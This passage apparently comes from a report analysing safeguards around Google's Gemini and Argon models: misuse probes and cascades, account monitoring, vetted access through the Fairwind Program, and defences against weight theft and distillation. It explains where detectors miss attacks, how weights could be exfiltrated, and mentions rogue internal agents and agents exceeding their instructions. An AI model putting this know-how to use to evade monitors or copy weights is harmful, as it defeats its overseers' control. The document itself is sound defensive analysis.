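The selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash overall and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. It did worse on attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps because only 41 training examples were of this kind. Training a probe directly on long prompts was also possible, but it was 22 times more expensive.

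In calculating the overall error, Kramár and colleagues chose to give a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They gave a false alarm on a harmless security question one twenty-fifth the weight of one on an ordinary prompt. A company more worried about missed attacks could prefer a different probe.

The researchers also searched for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe.

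Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. The experiments covered only prompts, so they don't show how well a probe could detect a reply that becomes harmful partway through. The new designs also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defences.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier detector

A probe and a language model can work together in a cascade. The developer sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and the probe's score s determines what happens to each prompt:

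- **s ≤ τ₁:** the prompt goes through.
- **τ₁ < s < τ₂:** the language model decides.
- **s ≥ τ₂:** the system flags the prompt.

If the probe uses c_p compute per prompt, the language model uses c_m, and the probe passes on a fraction q of prompts of average length, the average compute per prompt is c_p + q·c_m. Since the probe uses almost no compute, passing on 8% of prompts takes about 8% as much compute as sending them all to the language model.

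Kramár and colleagues found the lowest error when the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix to their paper gives the share as about 3%. They also found that a cascade of the two could make fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It can make fewer errors because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong, as with attacks in very long prompts. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

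### Why most alarms can be false

As with refusals, most alarms are mistakes when attackers are rare enough, even if the detector is accurate. If p is the share of conversations that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of them and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 1,010 alarms, of which 9.5 are real on average. More than 99% of the conversations it flags are not malicious.

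The developer then sends these alarms to a second detector, which catches 90% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The developer acts only when both detectors flag a conversation.

| Stage | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second, if its mistakes are independent | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
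| After the second, if it repeats 20% of the false alarms | 8.6 | 200 | 4% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes most of the false alarms but also lets more attackers through, about 1.4 of the 10 instead of 0.5. Most of the benefit disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes, for instance because both react to the vocabulary of security work. The second detector therefore has to use something the first doesn't, such as the rest of the conversation or who the user is.

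The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested is less strict, because a prompt with a high enough probe score skips the second check. Their selected probe also had a higher false alarm rate than the detector in this illustration, at 0.7%, which would produce 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. That rate comes from coding prompts, though, and ordinary conversation may be easier to tell apart from an attack.

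The data company Snowflake had the same problem when it tested a detector on records of AI agents working inside the company. According to Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21, or about 3%. Another 561 were authorised engineering and security work, and the rest were unclear. The confirmed cases included agents that exceeded their instructions as well as deliberate misuse, so malicious users accounted for an even smaller share of the flagged sessions.

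### Patterns across an account

An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The AI company Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). A detector that examines one request at a time could easily miss such an operation.

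Weak evidence can add up over many requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is five times as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. After n such questions, the odds that the user is an attacker are about:

odds = (1 / 100,000) × 5ⁿ

The probability of misuse is about 1 in 20,000 after one question, about 3% after five, and about 80% after eight. But this calculation treats each question as independent evidence. A professional security tester may ask all eight for the same innocent reason, so the real probability could be far lower.

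Shah and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could watch for the same warning signs as banks, which include sudden changes in activity, more transactions than expected from a customer, changes in who owns an account, and connections from high-risk countries. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, since a company may use far more AI after launching a product and most people in a high-risk country are not criminals. Users can also easily disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), so Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to prohibit VPNs to make this signal trustworthy.

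US banks must report transactions over $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several days or accounts to avoid the reports. Lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. By analogy, Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers penalise attempts to evade monitoring, including jailbreaks and letting unauthorised people use an account.

Splitting a project across many questions is harder to detect than splitting a payment into small transfers. A bank can add up a customer's transfers and compare the total with a fixed limit, but an AI developer has to judge whether twenty technical questions form one dangerous project. Attackers can also spread the questions over several companies' models, so that no single developer can see all of them.

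### What Google has done about abusive accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and other attackers, regularly reports on the misuse of AI. In February 2026, Google said that attackers had used AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware. It said it had disabled the associated accounts, and it also used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini.

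ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes two of the cases. Temp.HEX, a China-based group, used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan. Another group, UNC6148, used it to look for email addresses and account details as the first step in a phishing campaign against targets in Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled both groups' assets.

Software can also misuse a model. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* reports that in September 2025 Google tracked malware called HONESTCUE, which requested code through Gemini's API while running. Researchers thought a single attacker or small group was testing the idea.

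Stolen access makes enforcement harder. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that attackers have used exposed API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, and that a black market has grown up around AI access. Someone with a stolen key benefits from the real customer's good record, so a sudden change in how the account is used may be the best sign of misuse. Suspending the account also cuts off the victim.

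Google can also look for misuse using evidence from outside conversations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from Gemini and from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates security breaches. An investigation of a hacked company could lead to an account whose individual prompts looked harmless. But this evidence comes after an attack has begun, which may be too late to prevent severe harm.

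These cases are good evidence that Google can find and remove some organised attackers. They can't show how many others it missed, or whether the groups opened new accounts. Most involve espionage or fraud, where attackers make many attempts and Google can learn from each one. Someone planning a biological attack might leave far fewer traces.

Google DeepMind's safety report for Argon has a section called "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement", but it takes up less than one of the report's 217 pages. According to Zvi's summary, Google watches for intentional misuse through a variety of signals, uses several levels of classifiers and takes action against accounts.

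### Monitoring fine-tuning services

Shah and colleagues consider misuse much harder to detect when customers can fine-tune a closed model than in ordinary conversations. The customer supplies a whole dataset, which gives an attacker many more options. Even harmless-looking data can remove safeguards, as happened with circuit breaking, so a classifier that checks each example for dangerous content may find nothing wrong.

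The developer can reject a suspicious dataset or mix in examples of harmless behaviour. Another method, Safe LoRA, limits how fine-tuning can change the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small update to the weights. Safe LoRA removes the part of the update that would alter the model's safety training. In simplified form, if u is the update and a is a direction of length 1 associated with that training, the developer applies:

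u′ = u − (u · a)a

For example, if u is (3, 4) and a is (1, 0), the developer keeps only (0, 4). Shah and colleagues call the results promising. The method depends on finding the right direction, and a harmful change outside it would remain.

They also suggest having an internal team fine-tune the model and test it before the customer gets access. Testing could reveal damage that nobody would notice in the data, but it is slow and the team has to know what to look for.

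The developer can still monitor the customized model, but a probe trained on the original model may become less accurate because fine-tuning changes the activations the probe depends on. A separate language model that reads the text would not have this problem.

### Privacy and false accusations

Finding a pattern across conversations requires keeping them, or at least some record of them, but hospitals, law firms and other customers may not want an AI company to store their data.

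Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict with a service released as a public beta. Help Net Security explains that customers keep their conversations in their own encrypted cloud storage, where automated systems search for suspicious patterns. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and the customer's security team investigates the resulting alerts, which contain neither prompts nor replies. This is well suited to catching a rogue employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. But it would offer little protection against a customer that was itself the attacker if nobody outside that company followed up the alerts.

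False accusations are a problem even if no person reads the conversations. In the earlier illustration, acting only when both detectors agreed still left 10 false alarms per million conversations, or 10,000 per billion. An unnecessary caution added to a prompt does little harm, but losing an account can interrupt someone's work and cut them off from their files. More severe responses should therefore require stronger evidence, and people who lose access need a way to appeal.

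Some users are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Kramár and colleagues considered it acceptable for a classifier to occasionally flag harmless security questions, and the probe they selected flagged 6.71% of them. At that rate, a security researcher who asked 50 such questions a month would be flagged about three times and, like the biologist who keeps rewording a refused question, could lose access unless Google had already verified their identity.

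## Restricting powerful capabilities to vetted users

A model or a detector often can't distinguish an attacker from a defender by the wording of a request alone. With vetted access, the developer also checks who users are and what they want the model for, and gives a dangerous capability only to those who pass. Shah and colleagues divide this work into reviewing who gets access and configuring what each user can do.

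Vetting lets legitimate users use a capability that the developer might otherwise have to withhold from everyone. It also reduces the number of potential attackers who have access to it.

### Reviewing an applicant

The developer first needs a use-case policy, which sets out the purposes that justify access. Threat modelling and a cost-benefit analysis help the developer decide which purposes to allow. For example, a policy for cyber capabilities might let organisations test their own networks but nobody else's.

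Applicants can then submit a statement of intended use, which the developer compares with the policy. Many universities similarly require a review body to approve scientists' protocols for dual-use research, which could do harm as well as good. Anyone can write a convincing statement, though, so the developer also has to monitor whether a user's later requests match it. For example, a team that applied to scan its own hospital's software has no obvious reason to ask about a power company's control systems.

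The developer must also decide whether to trust the applicant. Shah and colleagues borrow most of this step from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules help combat money laundering and terrorist financing. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Banks ask for proof, such as a government-issued ID, and check the customer's name against lists of known or suspected terrorists.

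Banks run enhanced checks on riskier customers, such as those with ties to high-risk countries. A bank might ask for a full list of the people who ultimately own an organisation, so that a criminal can't hide behind a front company. It might also search the news for reports linking the customer to crime, or review past transactions by hand.

US guidance recommends that gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, compare each order with databases of known pathogens and verify that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

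Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers could do much the same. They could ask for ID, check terrorist lists and news reports, and read an applicant's past queries to judge how likely that person is to try to undermine the safeguards.

Vetting can establish someone's identity more easily than their intentions. A person planning a first attack may not be on any list, and a patient attacker could build up a clean record by asking harmless questions for months. Gene synthesis companies have an advantage over AI developers because they can compare a DNA sequence with a list of prohibited ones, though people still have to review near matches. Nobody could draw up a comparable list of dangerous questions about software.

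### Three ways to configure access

After deciding which users to trust, the developer has to build the restriction into its service. Suppose a hospital's security team has passed the review and another user has not been vetted. Both want the model to write code proving that a flaw in a patient records system is exploitable.

The simplest design is an API that only a small group can use. The hospital team has an account, so it gets its code. The unknown user can't send the dangerous request, but can't get harmless help with a tax form either, and the developer gives up most of its customers.

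With a permission check, everyone uses the same model, and the developer restricts only the dangerous capability:

1. A detector examines each request for signs that it calls for the capability.
2. If the detector finds none, the model answers as usual.
3. If it finds some, the system looks up whether the user has passed the review.
4. Users who have passed get an answer, and the system blocks everyone else.

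The hospital team gets its code after the system looks up its record, while the unknown user is refused the code but can still use the model for the tax form. Shah and colleagues note that a simple jailbreak can't bypass this layer, since talking a model out of a refusal doesn't change the user's record. However, the lookup never happens if the detector misses the request. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini missed some attacks, and a permission check that relied on such a probe alone would send those requests to the full model, where refusal training would be the main remaining obstacle.

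A permission check also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the detector wrongly flags a vetted user, the check lets them through, and they may not notice. The developer can therefore make the detector stricter without hampering the security professionals who set it off most often, as long as they have applied for access.

The remaining design uses two models, which Shah and colleagues call Model[with-X] and Model[no-X], where X is the dangerous capability. The developer might make Model[no-X] by filtering the training data or unlearning X. The hospital team sends its request to Model[with-X] through a separate, secured connection. The unknown user can reach only Model[no-X], which cannot write the code however they phrase the request.

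This design no longer depends on a detector, but it does depend on removing the capability properly, which is particularly hard for cyber skills.

| Design | Vetted hospital team | Unknown user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| API for a small group | Gets the code | Can't use the model | Shuts out harmless uses too |
| Permission check | Gets the code after a lookup | Gets no code if the detector recognises the request | Missed requests reach the full model |
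| Two models | Gets the code from Model[with-X] | Gets an answer from a model without the skill | Removal may be incomplete or damage other skills |

In all three designs, a hospital team that hadn't applied would fare no better than the unknown user.

Google has changed its position on separate cybersecurity models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, Google executive DeSouza recommended a strong general model with access controls around it, and customers were told not to expect a separate version for cybersecurity. In July 2026, Google announced a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. It reserved initial access for governments and trusted partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

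### What the Fairwind Program requires

Google made its vetting more formal on September 2, 2026, when it launched the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited access programme for Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Members initially got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model than Argon, together with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws in code.

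Google gives priority to three groups:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, telecommunications, energy and financial networks
- technology platforms whose software millions of other people rely on

More than 650 organisations take part. They include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*).

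Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page still set out strict terms in late November 2026. Google runs background checks on the security history and ethical record of organisations that apply. Members may use the models for dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised threat simulation (imitating an attack with permission), but only for defence or academic research.

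Members can give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and they must track how those employees use it. Each user must log in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which a fake website can't easily capture. Members may not share or sell their access.

The terms include most of what Shah and colleagues recommended: a list of permitted uses, a check on the applicant and rules for enforcing both. But Google runs background checks only on the organisation, which then chooses the individual users. Banks similarly let corporate customers decide which employees can make payments.

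### How Argon reached a wider public

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. At first, only Google's own teams and Fairwind members could use it, and only some of the 650 partners got access, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon para equipos*. These users received a version without the cyber guardrails, so a hospital security team in this group should be able to get exploit code that Argon is trained to refuse to others. The exemption Google announced was for cybersecurity, so it would not entitle the hospital to help with dangerous biology.

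At the launch, Google said it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary pre-release process while it gradually expanded access, The Indian Express reported. Google also planned to adjust the guardrails based on feedback from early testers.

About two weeks later, Google widened access to Argon to include developers and businesses through the paid API. Subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra got it in the Gemini app and in Search, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The Pro plan costs $20 a month in the United States. Users of the free service still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The main requirement for using the guarded version was now a subscription, which does not show that a user has good intentions. Google extended access to Fairwind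 at the same time, according to Punto Informatico.

Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer releases a weaker version first, then looks for misuse and assesses its safeguards before releasing the stronger one. Google partly did this by giving defenders Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber four weeks before Argon. With Argon itself, Google instead gave a few trusted users the least restricted version first and later released a more restricted one to the public.

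That order suits Google's other aim, which Flynn describes as giving defenders "a vital adaptation window" before attackers can exploit the new capabilities. It is less useful for testing the safeguards, because defenders who use Argon without cyber guardrails can report what the model can do but not how well those guardrails would stop an attacker. Two weeks is also a short time for a hospital to find its flaws, then test and install the repairs. Defenders keep their head start for longer if the public version reliably refuses to help attackers.

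Argon now comes in two versions, but unlike in the two-model design, Google distinguishes them by their guardrails. It promotes both for cybersecurity, so the public version probably still has most of the dangerous skill. Someone who found a good enough jailbreak might get much of what Fairwind members get. A real Model[no-X] would prevent this, but it would sacrifice Argon's defensive uses.

Biologists need a separate route to restricted capabilities. In July, Axios reported that Google was expanding access to its models and agents for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and that it had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year.

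### A company as gatekeeper

One objection to these programmes is that a private company decides who counts as trustworthy. TechRepublic pointed out that Google published no selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The Fairwind terms are clearer, but "security history" and "ethical operations" leave a lot to Google's judgement. For example, a hospital that has suffered a serious breach has a poor security history but may need the help most.

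Google also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind directs those that aren't yet customers to a page on getting started with Google Cloud. Access to a powerful defensive tool is therefore a reason to buy Google's other services. Some applicants are also Google's competitors, because it owns the security companies Wiz and Mandiant.

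The membership list is somewhat reassuring because it includes CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with Google in security. There is also a practical case for letting the developer choose members, since someone has to decide before the model is released, and Google can check applicants and close accounts without waiting for a new law.

Banks also choose their customers, but laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act specify what they must check. No equivalent law governs access to Argon. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told Axios in July that governments should establish a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could set the vetting criteria and hear appeals while Google carried out the checks, which would make it harder for the company to favour its own customers.

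### Small and foreign defenders

Fairwind gives priority to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. This is a sensible way to ration early access, but it leaves small organisations, which often have the weakest defences, until last. The terms also let members give access only to their internal security teams, and a rural clinic may not have one. An independent researcher who looks for flaws without a team would have trouble qualifying for the same reason.

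Google replies that smaller defenders can get help in other ways. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. According to Flynn, Google's charitable arm has also put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free, hands-on support to more than 1,250 US hospitals, public school districts and municipal utilities. Small organisations also benefit indirectly when a large software company uses Argon to fix a flaw in a common program, because installing the update gives them the same protection as a Fairwind member.

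These benefits are real but don't fully replace access. An update to common software doesn't fix a program that only one hospital uses, and the public models that CodeMender can use may refuse to write the code that proves a flaw is real.

Defenders outside the United States face further difficulties. Flynn describes the 650 partners as global, so Google doesn't exclude foreigners outright. But under the banking checks that Shah and colleagues use as a reference, ties to a high-risk country are a warning sign, which would count against people defending hospitals in those countries. The US government may also have views on who gets access. The Indian Express reports that the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos models became a point of contention with Washington, amid concerns that Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse them.

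A company that admits more foreign defenders has to rely on identity documents and ownership records that it may find harder to verify, but if it admits fewer, attackers can concentrate on the countries it left out. Google could compromise by giving these defenders finished patches instead of the model, since a patch is useful to them even if Google can't check who they are. Patches carry some risk too, because a skilled attacker can study one to learn what flaw it fixes.

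### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting also makes the approved accounts more valuable to steal. An attacker who takes over a Fairwind account gets the real user's good reputation and a model without cyber guardrails. Phishing-resistant login makes this harder, but an attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to use the account once the employee has logged in.

Resale is a different problem because the account holder cooperates. The ban on selling access should deter a well-known company, which has a contract and a reputation to lose, but it would do little to deter a front company set up to get approval and pass the access on. Google would have to catch such a company during the review. Checking who really owns the applicant, as banks do with their customers, would help.

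Insiders are harder still to screen out. An employee can pass every check and later turn to crime, or give in to a bribe or a threat. If each of n people has the same independent probability p of misusing or losing control of their access in a year, the probability of at least one incident is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. With 1,000 authorised people, the probability of an incident within a year is about 9.5%. If all 650 partners authorised 20 people each, the 13,000 users would bring the probability to about 73%. Even careful vetting can't keep the total risk low if the programme grows large enough, so a lot of the protection comes from the rule that only security teams get access.

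An incident need not end in severe harm, though. Members have to track their employees' use, and Google can suspend an account with unusual activity. Insiders also have to act under their own login, which makes them easier to identify afterwards. These controls work better against a long cyber operation, which leaves time to notice something, than against someone who needs only a few answers and asks for them during an ordinary working day.

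The same concern applies inside Google. According to Riley, thousands of its employees were using Argon by the launch. Both internal teams and Fairwind members received the version without cyber guardrails. The staff checks that the Framework relies on must therefore stop anyone who might misuse that version or copy its weights.

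## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Most of Argon's other safeguards depend on Google keeping the weights secure, because a thief could run a copy without monitoring or user checks and train it to stop refusing requests. Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that period would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A company also cannot undo a leak, and RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

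Shah and colleagues would protect everything from the training data to the classifiers that detect misuse, but they expect attackers to target the finished weights first. They propose three layers of defence: control over who has access, hardened computer systems, and encryption that continues while the model runs.

### Limiting who has access

Many teams help build a large model, so many people may end up with access to its weights. Under the principle of least privilege, a company gives access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. The rule applies to buildings and computing clusters as well as software. Staff must also prove their identity with something stronger than a password, such as a physical security key. A dedicated team monitors how people use their access, to remove any access they don't need and notice early if an outsider has tricked an employee.

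Assuming each vetted user poses a 1 in 10,000 risk per year, cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 lowers the yearly chance of an incident from about 9.5% to 0.3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A company can also require two people to approve any access to the weights. With the same invented figures, the chance that at least two of the 1,000 go wrong in the same year is about 0.5%, and they would still have to work together. This figure holds only if the two cases are unrelated, which they would not be if a criminal group bribed both people.

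Google also has to restrict its own software. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, reports that Google's June 2026 security roadmap lists the theft of model weights as one harm that a rogue AI agent inside the company might cause.

### Hardened systems and narrow interfaces

In the second layer, the company hardens every system that handles the weights, from pre-training to everyday use. It logs activity and looks for data leaving the system. It also finds and removes copies stored in the wrong place, because a thief could take a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server and bypass all the other precautions.

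Other programs should reach the model only through a narrow API, which passes on requests and answers but has no command for reading the weights. Researchers can then run experiments without being able to copy the weights. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the Framework's first version, considers this restriction more important than giving fewer people access, because it stops someone who has access from emailing the weights away.

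The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes them slow to copy. If S is their size and r is the fastest rate at which data can leave the system, copying them takes at least:

t = S / r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the system can send out 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. But a service that sends text to a million people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, needs 200 megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief could transfer the weights in under three hours.

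RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful for preventing theft, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The example suggests that who is right depends on where the company sets the limit. If it spread the million users evenly over 1,000 servers, each server would need only 0.2 megabytes per second, and a thief who controlled one server would need about 116 days to copy the weights.

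### Encryption while the model is running

Companies routinely encrypt stored files and data in transit. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker who has broken into the server may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

Hardware enclaves, which are protected areas that some processors provide, can help keep model weights from being stolen. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt data before sending it to memory. The enclave also isolates the model from other software on the same machine. Even someone who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data. AMD and Intel offer the technology on general-purpose processors, and Nvidia offers it on the H100, a chip for running AI models.

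Before trusting an enclave, a user or the owner of the weights can check it from a distance. This check, called attestation, typically works as follows:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code.
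4. If both are correct, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights, or the user sends a prompt.

If someone had added a line of code to copy the weights, the fingerprint would be different and the owner would not release the key.

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is safe, so a flaw in the approved program could still leak the weights. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and RAND lists attacks on protective hardware among the ways to steal weights. An enclave doesn't stop customers from asking harmful questions, and it doesn't change how the model answers them.

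Shah and colleagues consider enclaves easiest to use for inference (running a finished model). The program changes little at that stage, and the enclave protects the user's prompt as well as the weights. Training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure, because many chips constantly exchange updates to the weights and the company has to protect every connection between them. An enclave also hides information that engineers need to find out why a training run is failing.

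The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. Cryptographers are also working on ways to compute directly on encrypted data without special hardware, but Shah and colleagues still considered these methods too inefficient for large language models in 2025.

### RAND's five security levels

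To help companies decide how much security they need, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and multi-factor authentication |
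| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces and a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
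| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight, because a state may have found flaws that nobody else knows about and could get through several layers.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND considered SL5, the highest level, impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a set of requirements for AI data centres, but companies still have to build and test the systems it describes.

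### The level Google chose for misuse

Version 3.1 of the Framework recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach any of the three misuse CCLs, which cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Earlier versions recommended SL2, to which Google DeepMind now adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, an insider-risk team, inspections of training data for tampering and round-the-clock incident response. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the change especially valuable now that AI companies increasingly recognise insider threats as serious.

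The new level is meant to guard against much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but comes with no promise of the same protection. Google reserves SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for those that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. SL3 is the only level at which Google mentions measures to stop a person from accessing the weights on their own.

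In 2024, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* criticized a similar gap. It objected that some staff would keep unilateral access to model weights until the highest security level, although Anthropic had announced a two-person rule almost a year earlier. It also called it disappointing that Google rated its existing security at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. According to AGORA, level 0 meant industry-standard controls such as multi-factor authentication and basic access restrictions. Google has since replaced that scale with RAND's, and says its actual security may often exceed the levels Google recommends.

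#### Whether it is enough against states

On RAND's scale, SL4 is the lowest level that should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. Google's recommendations for misuse are all below SL4, and the company gives a different reason in each domain.

Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more skilled group could steal the weights and sell them to those people, or publish them online for anyone to download. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build.

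Google's cybersecurity recommendation is the hardest of the three to defend, because Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them. It expects automated defences and society's adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so it doesn't think higher security is worth the harm to innovation. However, people can adapt to a theft only if someone discovers it, and RAND says most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

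The argument is stronger for manipulation. Google expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale attempts.

Google is right that higher levels are expensive. RAND expects SL4 to require significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and its experts disagreed about the benefits. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the doubters are right, the extra spending might add little protection against those states, though it could still stop less determined states.

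Google says its precautions do little good unless other companies take them too, because a state could steal a similar model from a less careful developer. The Framework lets Google accept a lower level of security if it matches what other developers use for comparable models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Copying a model through its API

An attacker may not need to break in. Shah and colleagues note that sending a model enough requests can sometimes reveal its approximate weights or details of its architecture, as Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. An attacker can also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training a second model to imitate them.

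Attempts of this kind on Google's models increased during 2025 and came from companies and researchers around the world, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google usually shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the campaign tried to obtain the full version. Google says it recognised the attempt in real time and protected the hidden reasoning.

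A campaign of that size is more likely to copy a skill than a whole model. At 1,000 tokens each, 100,000 answers would come to 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 megabytes of text. RAND mentions a rumour that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded 10 terabytes, which is about 25,000 times as much.

Google blocked the associated accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Android Authority. It may also take legal action, and it uses defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly customers can send requests if such attacks prove plausible. RAND includes a cap on requests per login from SL3 upwards.

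Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google was assessing threats to its own products and cast itself as both victim and hero. It also finds Google's description of the copying as intellectual property theft somewhat loaded. A competitor that wants a cheaper chatbot is a different problem from someone planning an attack, but the competitor's copy could still help attackers because it would lack Google's monitoring and might lack Gemini's refusals.

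Refusal training offers some protection against distillation, because an imitator can't learn from answers the model never gives. This should work better for biological weapons than for cyber attacks, where ordinary programming answers teach many of the skills an attacker needs. The Fairwind Program's version of Argon would be a particularly attractive target because it has no cyber guardrails.

Even if the weights and the API were perfectly protected, the knowledge of how to build such a model could still leak. A later report by RAND covers these algorithmic insights, which are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer who changes jobs can't memorize terabytes of weights but may well remember how to train a better model. The new employer would still need the data and computing power to use that knowledge.

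### What outsiders can verify

People outside Google can't check who has access to Gemini's weights or look for forgotten copies, whereas anyone with an account can test whether Gemini refuses a request. Google DeepMind publishes its plans for safeguards and results from its model evaluations. The company says it tests its security infrastructure through simulated break-ins, but the Framework does not commit it to publishing the results.

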